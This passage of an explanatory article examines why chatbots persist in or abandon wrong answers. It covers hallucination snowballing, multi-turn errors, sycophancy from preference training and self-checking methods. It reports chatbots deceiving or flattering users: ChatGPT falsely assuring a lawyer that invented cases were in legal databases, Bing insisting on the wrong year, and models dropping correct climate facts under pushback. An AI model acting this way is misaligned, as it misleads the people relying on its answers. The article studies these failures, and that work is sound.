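| Flights | 410 | 97% | 442 | 94% |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%. (The ChatGPT average uses 68.6% for the senators, but the published count, 98 of 153, works out at 64%.)

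This is good evidence that a lack of knowledge doesn't explain every invented detail. But the claims tested were false, so a model biased towards answering "no" would appear to recognise many of them as false. ChatGPT didn't answer "no" to everything, since it accepted most of its false factors, but GPT-4's higher scores could partly reflect this bias.

The yes-or-no form of the problem has largely disappeared. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, ChatGPT's average error rate fell from 60% to 9% and GPT-4's from 83% to 4%, because the models worked through the problem before giving an answer. Many current chatbots do this without being told to. Step-by-step reasoning didn't remove snowballing from the errors that remained. In 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, the reasoning contained a false step that the model could identify as false when asked about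 it separately. Making word choice more random didn't help either.

The senator questions come closest to a question about a college president. Asked about New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale, but in a new session it said Hale's college was Bowdoin. Similarly, a chatbot that had named Helen Price as president might add that she had never held another post at Alder Falls, though in a fresh conversation it would correctly call her the provost. The model has read nothing about Whitfield, however, so even in a fresh conversation it may have no basis for rejecting "Whitfield took office in 2019". It produces an appointment date for him both because it lacks the fact and because the name in the context prompts it to give one.

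### When a conversation starts badly

Zhang and colleagues looked at errors within a single reply, while Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied conversations over several messages. They took 600 tasks, such as writing a short program, querying a database or solving a school maths problem, and split each into pieces. In one problem, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Over the next messages, the user adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. Fifteen models tried each task ten times with the whole instruction in one message and ten times in pieces, and other conditions brought the total to more than 200,000 conversations.

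Scores were on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list recovered nearly all of the loss, so splitting the information had not removed anything important. The models' best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between a model's good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. The models could usually still do the task, but their success depended much more on how the conversation happened to go.

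Laban and Hayashi attribute part of this to early answers. In the programming and maths tasks, when models first proposed a solution in the opening fifth of the conversation, they averaged 30.9. When they waited until the last fifth, they averaged 64.4, and all 15 models scored higher when they answered later. The problems that models answer early might also be harder, so the comparison does not prove that answering early caused the lower scores. Solutions also grew longer with each attempt, as models added new requirements to old guesses without removing the guesses, which is another sign that early answers affect later ones.

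A smaller experiment with two models comes closer to isolating the effect. After giving the information in pieces over a conversation, the simulated user repeated all of it in one final message. GPT-4o then scored 77, compared with 59 without the repetition and 91 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The corresponding scores for GPT-4o-mini were 67, 50 and 84. Since the final message contained all the information, the remaining gap between the repeated and new-conversation scores must come from the earlier messages. Those included the user's messages as well as the model's replies, so the replies may not account for the whole gap.

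Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute the explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They attribute the drop to misunderstandings of what users mean rather than to unreliability in the models. That is plausible when a user reveals a task in fragments, but it would explain much less about Alder Falls, since "Who is the president?" is hard to misunderstand.

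The 39% figure doesn't apply to such a question either. Laban and Hayashi found no clear loss in a translation task, where the model could handle each new batch of sentences separately, and they expect larger losses on complex writing tasks than on tasks with a short answer. Their advice to users still applies. If a conversation has gone wrong, they recommend starting a new one with all the information in the first message, since persisting in the old one rarely helped.

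### Later replies and earlier mistakes

Newer models still make more errors as some conversations go on. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, wrote 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model generated two natural follow-up questions based on the replies, so each conversation had three replies. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge then looked up the sources, using the full text where it could, to check whether they existed and supported the claims.

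The table gives the percentage of claims that failed this check. For programming, it gives the percentage of replies with an invented package, function or installation command. The researchers used 100 questions from each of the first three subjects to limit costs.

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
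| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | No | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Yes | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

These rates look much worse than those for short factual questions, partly because a true statement with a bad citation counts as a failure here. Both models date from late 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Search greatly lowered the rates in research and medicine, but it slightly raised Claude's rate in programming and GPT-5.2's in law.

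Failure rates rose from the first reply to the third in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, and they often saw the same false reference come back. Their own count suggests that this explains only some of the later errors. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of its 166 faulty first-reply references, or 20%, the highest share of the seven models they counted. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. Since most faulty references never reappeared, most of the later errors must have been new. A false reference could still encourage new errors without being repeated, but the follow-up questions may simply have asked for finer details that were harder to source.

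In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on. The researchers suggest that these conversations began with broad requests and narrowed to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. The user's next request can therefore influence the answer more than the model's earlier replies do.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure that pull directly in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*. They use "contextual inertia" to mean a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even when new information contradicts it. In one of their examples, a user asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy and reveals the details one at a time: six weeks, twice a week, two hours a session. Before the user gives the price, the model speculates about what John would pay "if the insurance covers 80%" of the cost, though the user has never mentioned insurance. When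 the user says the price is $125 an hour, the model works out the correct total of $3,000, then applies the 80% coverage it made up and answers $600.

To find out how common this is, the researchers collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, using only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it had all the information at once. GPT-4o then assigned each failure to one of three causes: an earlier reply was wrong and the model carried the error forward, an earlier reply was acceptable in itself but misleading once more information arrived, or the earlier replies were fine and the model made its mistake in the last one. The first two causes accounted for 70% to 90% of the failures, depending on the model and setting, and for more than 70% in two stronger OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o3.

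The selection makes these percentages higher than they would be for errors in general. The researchers left out problems that the models found hard in a single message, which excluded many failures that earlier replies would not have caused. The percentages also depend on one language model's judgement of why another failed, and that model could easily blame a wrong earlier reply. They support the claim that models often carry errors forward on problems they can solve, but they provide little evidence about questions on a college the model has hardly read about.

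Two other results don't depend on assigning blame. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated how closely the final answers resembled the replies before them. In both sets of ratings, the resemblance was about as strong in conversations that ended wrongly as in those that ended correctly, so the models seem to have kept good and bad reasoning alike. The researchers also let models attempt the last reply eight times. Giving the information in pieces cut the success rate of a single attempt by more than 20% on average, but it cut the chance of at least one success in eight by less than 7%. The models could still produce the right answer, but the conversation had made it less likely on any one attempt.

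### Three chatbots that would not back down

The best-known cases of doubling down come from users' conversations. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, a user asked where he could see the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened the previous December. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet because the year was 2022. When the user objected, it kept insisting it was 2022, suggested that his phone was faulty and accused him of being rude. Old training data could explain the first answer, but not why the chatbot then explained away his evidence. One would expect it to do that if it was producing text to fit the year it had already given.

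The second case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury lawsuit in New York. In 2023, a lawyer in the case filed a brief that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it claimed to have double-checked and said the case was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. It gave the same assurance about the others. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. ChatGPT's claim about the databases is the same kind of invention as the press release about Whitfield, because a real case would be found there.

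A more recent case involves a fact that anyone can check. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which a content creator known as Husk asks ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". It answers three, then spells the word correctly, with all four e's, and still answers three. Husk repeatedly points out that it has just spelled out four. It finally replies "Alright", but when he asks whether it agrees, it answers, "No, it's still three."

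The chatbot had told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied online that voice mode still used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but had not done so here. Husk asked why a user's objection didn't trigger the handoff, and the employee called this a good point. The older model may well explain the miscount, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot stuck to "three" when its own spelling contained the evidence against it. By the end, the context also contained several statements that the answer was three, and if the commitment view is right, each would make another more likely.

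These cases don't show how common doubling down is. People share strange conversations, such as those in which a chatbot argues about the year or the spelling of a word, and rarely share ones in which a chatbot corrects itself after the first objection.

### Why a committed model would give way

Chatbots that defend some wrong answers often drop others as soon as a user questions them. When Little told ChatGPT in March 2023 that the reviews it had described did not exist, it immediately apologized. Around the same time, ChatGPT was confirming that the invented cases in *Mata* were real. If it stood by the cases because of what it had already said, it should have stood by the reviews for the same reason.

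The wording of the follow-ups may explain some of the difference. The lawyer asked whether a case was real, which left both answers open, and the easiest continuation of a conversation full of citations was to say yes. Little stated that the reviews did not exist. His objection became part of the context, and in ordinary writing an apology is a natural response to a complaint. Under this mechanism, the model's next words only have to fit the whole conversation, and no rule gives its own earlier words more weight than the user's. Once the user has objected, either defending the answer or retreating from it would fit.

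That preserves the mechanism but weakens the theory, because a theory that allows for both "It's still three" and an immediate apology has to predict when each will occur. It does this fairly well when the user hasn't objected. After a neutral re-ask or a request for a source, nothing in the context conflicts with the earlier answer, so the chatbot should repeat it or elaborate on it. The theory can also explain what happens after the chatbot changes its answer from Marsh to Whitfield. Whitfield is then the latest answer in the context, so the chatbot gives details about him when next asked for details.

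The theory is less useful for explaining how models respond to a direct objection. Laban and Hayashi found that models give extra weight to the beginning and end of a conversation. When a model summarised documents that the user had supplied over eight messages, 20% of its citations were to documents from the eighth message, compared with 8% for those from the second or third. An objection has this advantage because it is always in the latest message. But the user's objection to the voice chatbot was also in the latest message and didn't work, so the position of the words evidently doesn't determine on its own whether a model changes its answer.

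In Chen and colleagues' experiments with corrections, the user first supplied some wrong facts and then replaced them one by one. Single-attempt success fell by about 10%, half the loss when the user only added information, and four small models still reached the right answer between 59% and 81% of the time. This suggests that an explicit correction can weaken the influence of earlier replies. However, these users were correcting their own mistakes and supplied the right facts, unlike a user who only asks "Are you sure?"

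None of the four experimental studies tests that kind of challenge. Zhang and colleagues checked the false claims in new sessions, Laban and Hayashi's simulated users never disputed an answer, and Fan and colleagues' simulated users asked the next natural question. These studies measure how errors persist when nobody objects to them. To compare the influence of an earlier answer with that of an objection, a tester could put the sentence "The president is Thomas Whitfield" in the chatbot's earlier reply in one set of conversations and in the user's message in another, then ask "Are you sure?" in both. If the chatbot defended the claim more often when the sentence was its own, that would support the commitment view. If it dropped the claim equally fast in both, its own earlier words would have no special influence on it once the user expressed doubt.

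## The view that the model gives way to the user

A chatbot might correctly name Ruth Okafor as president of the invented Alder Falls College, then switch to Daniel Marsh when the user writes "Are you sure?" Many researchers blame sycophancy for this kind of switch, which neither a missing fact nor the pull of the chatbot's earlier words can explain. In their view, developers trained chatbots to write replies that people like, and people tend to like agreement, so the chatbots learned to treat a user's doubt as a reason to change the answer.

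### How training can reward agreement

After pretraining, developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters read two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that it produces replies with higher scores. In the usual version, the reward model's scores r for replies A and B satisfy

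P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose a user writes "I thought it was Thomas Whitfield", and raters compare two replies. One politely maintains that the president is Okafor, and the other apologises and agrees on Whitfield. The raters have never heard of Alder Falls, and 60% of them prefer the apology. The reward model will learn to score the apology about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

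The last step can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version, training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the original model apologised 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the trained model will apologise about 86% of the time. If β is 1, it will do so only about 14% of the time. The same raters' preferences can therefore produce a very compliant chatbot or a fairly steady one, depending on the penalty.

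This can happen even when the raters are careful. Users often object because an answer is wrong, so an apology may well be the better reply in most of the comparisons. A reward model that can't check who runs Alder Falls could still learn that an apology is a good response to an objection.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave the best-known evidence for this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five chatbots, which often withdrew correct answers when a user questioned them. They also found that, in comparisons made for training, raters were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written reply that endorsed a user's mistake over a correct one. This is good evidence that training creates an incentive to agree with the user, but it doesn't show how much of a current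 chatbot's behaviour comes from that incentive, particularly as some developers now train against sycophancy.

### What happens when the user disagrees

The FlipFlop experiment, which Philippe Laban and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure how models react when a user challenges an answer without giving a reason. They asked ten models questions from seven tasks and then challenged the answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers. Some changes corrected wrong answers, but average accuracy fell by 17%, so more of them must have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

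In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London released a report on AI and climate information that found a similar problem with facts that models usually get right. Heath (2026) writes in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy dropped by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed with correct climate facts. After repeated prompting, every model endorsed false statements, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. The researchers examined 33 models and used 15 of them for this experiment.

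Press accounts differ on how quickly the models gave way. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report as finding that models "pivoted" eight times out of ten as soon as the user mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* makes a much weaker claim, that eight in ten of the shifts to wrong answers came at the first mild disagreement. The second version fits the other figures better. The models began with about 90% of the straightforward questions right. If they had dropped eight in ten of those answers at the first disagreement, their accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points, more than twice the reported drop.

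A fall from 90% to between 55% and 59% is still large, since the models lost more than a third of their right answers. The causes of climate change appear in an enormous amount of text, so the fall suggests that chatbots give way even on subjects that are well covered in their training data. IBTimes UK reports that the researchers partly blame training that rewards agreeable and validating replies. That is plausible, but the fall in accuracy alone doesn't establish the cause. Every model was also found to agree eventually, but a model can meet that description by endorsing a few false claims under repeated pressure while keeping most of its other answers.

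A model that passes one test of this kind may fail another. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a set of fixed test conversations from February 2024, used to check whether a model wrongly admits a mistake after a correct answer. Models released within a year of the test already had near-perfect scores. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write challenges, rewarding it whenever the target model gave way. At each step, this challenger chose a general strategy, wrote a message based on it, and learned from the target's reply. The researchers penalised it for reusing its own phrases so that it would not repeat itself.

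After a few thousand queries to a target model, an average of 45% of the challenges succeeded. A near-perfect score on a fixed list of challenges is therefore weak evidence of steadiness, because developers may have stopped a model from giving way to "Are you sure?" but not to some other wording. The result doesn't mean that a current chatbot drops 45% of its right answers, since ordinary users don't optimise their objections over thousands of attempts.

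### When the user supplies the falsehood

When a user only challenges an answer, the model has to find a new one itself, but a user can also suggest one. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) tests how models respond to false suggestions about films and books. In its procedure, called HAUNT, a model first writes true and false statements about a particular work, then labels each one true or false. Finally, a simulated user brings up the false statements in conversation as if they were true.

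The second step makes HAUNT more informative than a test that only counts concessions. If a model has written a claim as a falsehood and labelled it false again when asked, ignorance probably doesn't explain why it later agrees with the claim. Zhang and colleagues used similar reasoning in their snowballing experiments, but in HAUNT the pressure comes from the user's words instead of the model's own.

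In the audit led by the Rochester Institute of Technology, researchers asked five chatbots more than 40,000 questions, using the 1,000 top-rated films on IMDb and the 1,000 most downloaded novels, according to the university's news release *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*. Claude resisted falsehoods best, and ChatGPT and Grok did moderately well. Gemini and DeepSeek accepted and repeated falsehoods nearly half the time. The latest version of a model was not always the most resistant.

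Researchers repeatedly asked chatbots, "What about the scene with the Hitler reference?" The chatbots reported such scenes in far more films than contain them, and agreement rose by 28% when the researchers nudged them again. The chatbots often put accurate historical details about Hitler into invented scenes with the film's real characters. A chatbot asked "What about President Whitfield's inauguration?" could likewise describe an event that never happened, setting it in a real campus hall with the real provost, Helen Price, giving the welcome.

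HAUNT has no outside answer key, so it measures whether a model is consistent, not whether it is right. None of the five models was fully consistent even in telling its own truths from its own falsehoods. If a model wrongly labelled a real scene as invented and then accepted it as real after a nudge, the audit could count the correction as a failure. This is probably uncommon for famous films, but it would be a serious problem for a college that appeared little in the model's training data.

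Repetition is another form of pressure. *Study*, a September 2026 news release from the University of Arizona, describes research in *Scientific Reports* on how seven models behave in long conversations. The researchers repeated false statements to the models and also tried increasingly argumentative messages. Under repetition, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm a false statement and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least likely. Under argument, DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret.

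Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it, and then accepted it again, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, warned that a user relying on such a model for a critical decision would get one answer or the other by chance, depending on when they stopped asking. A steady habit of deferring to the user wouldn't produce this pattern, because the user kept making the same claim. It might come from random word choice, or from the model's own earlier rejections, which stay in the context along with the user's repetitions.

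Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) corrected their errors every time the researchers gave them a second chance. But a model that reversed its answer whenever anyone returned to the subject would also correct all its errors, and it would change all its right answers to wrong ones.

All seven models were already old when the study appeared. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025, and GPT-3.5 powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Slepian said the same faults had remained throughout the three years of the research, but results from these models can't establish that current ones share them. The finding that all seven were more susceptible on obscure topics is perhaps more likely to hold for newer models. If a tendency to please users were the whole explanation, it isn't obvious why the topic would matter.

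### Corrections that a user can miss

A chatbot can also reject a user's mistake so gently that the user doesn't notice. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and false statements in five languages. The researchers presented each statement in different ways. Sometimes they asked whether it was true. In other prompts, a student asked for related study resources, or a professor asked for academic papers about it. Neither asked whether the statement was true, so the model had to raise the error itself.

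The researchers then labelled individual phrases rather than whole replies. They distinguished explicit refutation, such as "is false", from indirect pushback, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". They also marked praise and confirmation. Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of native speakers.

The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors. They combined pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all these replies, or about 45% of the replies containing pushback. Gemini 2.5 Pro combined them most often, in 60.1% of its replies. Mixed replies tended to begin with the praise or confirmation. Models objected less when the user said a statement came from a textbook than when the user said it came from a friend.

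For example, a student might ask for articles about "President Whitfield's plans for Alder Falls". The chatbot could call this an excellent topic, suggest some search terms, and mention near the end that recent sources may refer to Ruth Okafor as president. A student who skims the reply for search terms will probably still think Whitfield is president, even though the reply contains the right name. In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that such ambiguous replies may fail to correct a false belief, and that readers may take a correction as neutral or even as agreement.

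These errors were in the user's first message, not in a follow-up to the chatbot's answer, but the finding still affects how to read the follow-up studies. A grader who gives each reply one label might record a correction that a real user would miss. The grader could also make the opposite mistake, since a chatbot may open with "You're right to question that" and then repeat its original answer.

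### When giving way makes sense

A user's objection can be evidence, but whether it should change the model's answer depends on how confident the model was before. Suppose a model gives Okafor a probability of 55% and Marsh 45%, and the user writes, "I thought it was Daniel Marsh." If users are three times as likely to write this when Marsh is the president than when Okafor is, the odds for Marsh rise from 45:55 to 135:55. His probability becomes about 71%, and the model should change its answer. If the model had started at 99% for Okafor, the same remark would raise Marsh only to about 3%, and the model should keep its answer.

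A bare challenge is a weaker reason to change the answer. Suppose a model gives Okafor 60%, Marsh 25% and Price 15%, and users are twice as likely to write "Are you sure?" after a wrong answer. After the challenge, the probabilities become about 43%, 36% and 21%. This justifies sounding less confident, but Okafor is still the model's best answer.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, argue that earlier studies overlooked this kind of uncertainty and so overstated sycophancy. To separate the two, they first measured how much a model's answers varied before anyone challenged them. They asked six open models each question 100 times and GPT-5.4 each question 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of words. From the share p of answers that went to each option, they calculated the entropy

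H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two options. A model that named Okafor in all 100 runs would have H = 0, and one that named Okafor in 50 and Marsh in 50 would have H = 1.

Next, they gave the model four possible answers to choose from. After it chose, they suggested a fifth answer, which was always wrong, and asked it to decide between that and its original choice. They call a switch "pure sycophancy" if H was 0, because in their view the model had no doubt that could explain it. If H was above 0, they call the switch uncertainty-driven. The table gives the share of answers that the model switched.

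| Subject | Seven-model average, H = 0 | Seven-model average, H above 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty clearly affects how often models change their answers. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B changed 7% of its economics answers when they had been the same every time and 77% when they had varied. Uncertainty may also explain why the models in the Arizona study did worse on obscure topics. But the sycophancy view is still plausible, because models also abandoned a fair number of answers that they had given every time. In medical diagnosis, Qwen 2.5 32B changed almost half of those answers.

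The boundary between the two categories is less clear than it appears in the table. A model that gives a rival answer 1% of the time will produce 100 identical answers in more than a third of such tests (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so H = 0 doesn't prove complete certainty. Also, each question originally had ten answer options, but the conversation began with only four. If the model preferred a wrong answer that had been left out, the user could happen to suggest it. The researchers would then count the model's switch as conformity, even though the model was returning to its own preference.

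This matters most for their test of plausible suggestions, in which they held back the wrong answer the model had chosen most often and then proposed it. Models switched more often than they did after random suggestions, even when H was 0. Deference may explain some of that increase, but some could come from models that had favoured the proposed answer from the start.

Sycophancy could also explain why models switch answers more often when they are uncertain. Guo and colleagues argue that if training for agreeableness were the only cause, uncertainty would not affect how often a model switched, but the idealised training calculation above suggests otherwise. If a habit of agreeing multiplies the odds of the user's answer by ten, the probability of that answer rises from 50% to about 91%, but from 1% to only about 9%. A fixed bias towards the user therefore matters most when the model is unsure.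 Sensible use of the user's opinion also multiplies the odds, so both explanations predict more switching under uncertainty. They differ in that a sycophantic model gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves.

How much weight a user's suggestion deserves depends partly on who the user is. Models were generally more likely to accept a suggestion from "the attending physician" or a panel of senior economists. This may be reasonable, because an attending physician's view of a diagnosis is usually worth more than a stranger's, and the models had no way to tell that the expert in this experiment was always wrong. But users can easily invent authority, and a chatbot can't check whether someone who writes "I work in the provost's office" really does.

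The study also leaves open whether preference training is the cause. Guo and colleagues tested only models already tuned to follow instructions, and they recommend comparing these with base models. The tuned models differed widely. In economics, Olmo 3.1 32B switched 5.6% of the answers it had given uniformly, while Qwen 2.5 32B switched 20%. Tuned chatbots are therefore not always very compliant, and they can even be stubborn, as when ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's.

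### How an apology can lead to another wrong name

A model can both give way to the user and stick to its own earlier words in the same conversation. Suppose a model asked in fresh conversations for the president of Alder Falls names Marsh 60% of the time, Price 25% and Okafor 15%. It answers Marsh, and the user writes, "Are you sure?" The model begins its reply with "I apologise for the mistake. The president is actually". These words commit it to changing its answer before it has produced a new name, much as GPT-4's opening "No" committed it to an answer before it had worked out whether a number was prime.

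Repeating Marsh would contradict the apology. If the model excludes him and keeps the other two names in the same proportion, it will name Price 62.5% of the time and Okafor 37.5%. The user was right to doubt Marsh, but the most likely next answer, Price, is also wrong.

The apology is more harmful when the first answer was right. If the model had named Okafor and then apologised for a mistake, any other name it gave would be wrong, however carefully it chose. A model that reasoned through the question before starting its visible reply might avoid this, because it could find that it had no better candidate than Okafor.

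Suppose instead that the chatbot has moved from Marsh to Price. The user now suggests Whitfield, and the chatbot apologises again and agrees. The user has supplied no evidence, and the context now contains three wrong names and two apologies. A user might still reasonably think that the chatbot is getting closer to the truth, because each apology looks like a correction. If the user asks "Are you sure?" once more, the chatbot may well apologise for Whitfield and go back to Marsh.

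## The view that well-chosen follow-up questions expose and repair errors

"Are you sure?" can push a chatbot from one wrong name to another because it gives the model nothing to check. Some researchers and teachers think more specific questions would get better answers. If a chatbot says Thomas Whitfield is president of the invented Alder Falls College, the user can ask when he took office, whom he succeeded, or what evidence there is for and against the claim. The user can then compare the replies with one another or with the college's website.

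Supporters of this view argue that a model often has the information to correct its answer, but that the first question failed to bring it out. The snowballing experiments support this to some extent, since GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims in a new session. Several research groups have turned the idea into step-by-step methods, but tested them mostly on models from 2023 or earlier, which were far weaker than current ones.

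### Cross-examining the chatbot

A lawyer who can't disprove a witness's story directly may ask about its details until two answers conflict. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) tests this method on language models. An examiner model questions a claim made by an examinee model. In two of the three set-ups, the same model played both roles, with different instructions for each.

The examiner reads the claim and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time. After reading the answers, the examiner may ask more questions, for up to five rounds. It then declares the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee claimed that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

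Suppose the examinee claims that Whitfield is president of Alder Falls. The examiner asks when he took office, whom he succeeded and what he did before. The examinee answers that he took office in 2019, succeeded Daniel Marsh, and had been a dean at another college. Nothing in this story is obviously wrong. The examiner then asks when Marsh was president, and the examinee answers 2014 to 2025. Whitfield can't have succeeded him in 2019, so the examiner rejects the claim. The contradiction shows that the examinee's answers can't all be true, but not who the president is. The question about Marsh exposed the contradiction because the examinee's training data contained plenty of real information about him. If the examiner had asked only about Whitfield, the examinee could have invented a consistent career.

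Cohen and colleagues tested the method on about 1,000 factual questions from each of four collections. With ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) in both roles and a majority vote of three examinations, the method caught between 76% and 84% of the wrong claims. When they instead asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, yes or no, it answered no for only 18% to 36% of the wrong claims.

The examiner also rejected some right answers. On the hardest collection, ChatGPT's first answers were right 46% of the time, and 87% of the claims the examiner rejected were wrong. Out of 1,000 claims, that works out to rejecting about 457 of the 544 wrong ones and 68 (15%) of the 456 right ones. By the same calculation, it rejected about 4% of the right claims on an easier collection. A user who treated every rejection as proof of an error would therefore discard some correct names, especially on subjects the model handles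 badly.

It is less clear that the later rounds of questions helped. Cohen and colleagues report that leaving them out lowered GPT-3's combined score for detecting errors from 78 to 68.3 on one collection. But the 78 came from running the examination three times and taking a vote. A single examination with the later rounds scored 68.5, almost the same as without them. Unless the 68.3 also came from a vote, most of the gain came from repeating the examination.

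The researchers also read 96 of the examinations. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given it other false answers. They suggest that the model had learned false facts that agreed with one another. The error about Daniel Marsh would be even harder to catch, because the supporting facts about him are true. He took office in 2014 and ran the college for years. To catch it, the examiner would have to ask whether anyone had succeeded him.

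### Checking a draft without looking at it

Cross-examination can reject a name but doesn't supply a better one. A method called Chain-of-Verification tries to do both. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, describe four steps, all of which the same model carries out. On Alder Falls, they might go like this:

1. The model drafts an answer: "Helen Price has been president of Alder Falls College since 2021."
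2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "What post does Helen Price hold?" and "Who succeeded Daniel Marsh?"
3. It answers those questions: "Provost" and "Ruth Okafor".
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a corrected reply that names Okafor.

The third step works best if the draft is not in the model's context. If it is, the model may repeat the error, as the commitment view would predict. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore also tried putting the questions to the model in a separate prompt, which amounts to a fresh conversation.

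The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, tested this checking method on Llama 65B, an open model from the company. On 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", only 17% of the names in the model's first lists were right. Checking raised this to 29% when the model could see its draft while answering the checking questions, and to 36% when it couldn't. When it also answered each checking question in a separate prompt, the figure was 32%. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but correctly answered Chicago when asked where she was born.

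These gains came mostly from deleting names. The average list lost about three-quarters of its wrong names (from 2.95 to 0.68) but also more than a third of its right ones (from 0.59 to 0.38). The method did better on short biographies, where the share of facts that passed an automatic check rose from 56% to 71%. The average biography shrank from 16.6 facts to 12.3, which implies that wrong facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 while the number of right ones hardly changed.

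A question about a college president leaves less room for this kind of improvement. When the researchers asked about the listed people one at a time, the model answered correctly about 70% of the time, but these questions were also easier. To list politicians born in Boston, a model has to think of people who meet two conditions, while to answer a checking question it only has to recall where one person was born. "Who is the president of Alder Falls College?" is already about as simple as a checking question. The method would help mainly through related facts, such as Price's actual post. If it deletes the only name in an answer, the result is an abstention.

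The wording of the questions also mattered. On a harder set of lists, 22% of the final names were right when the model checked itself with open questions, compared with 19% when it used yes-or-no questions. The difference is small for a set of 55 questions, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained. A user who doubts Price would therefore do better to ask what post she holds than to ask whether she is the president.

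A model can't check a fact against information it never learned. In the biography test, Llama with Chain-of-Verification scored higher overall than Perplexity's chatbot, which could search the web, but Perplexity did better on very rare facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers if the model has no outside data, and combines it with retrieval (fetching documents for the model to read). If the draft names Marsh and says he took office in 2014, the model may well ask itself when Marsh took office, answer 2014, and leave the draft unchanged.

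### Asking the same question ten times

Another way to test an answer is to ask the same question in several new conversations and see whether the answer changes. A model with good information about a person should give much the same facts each time, while details it invents should vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this method to check text sentence by sentence without any outside source.

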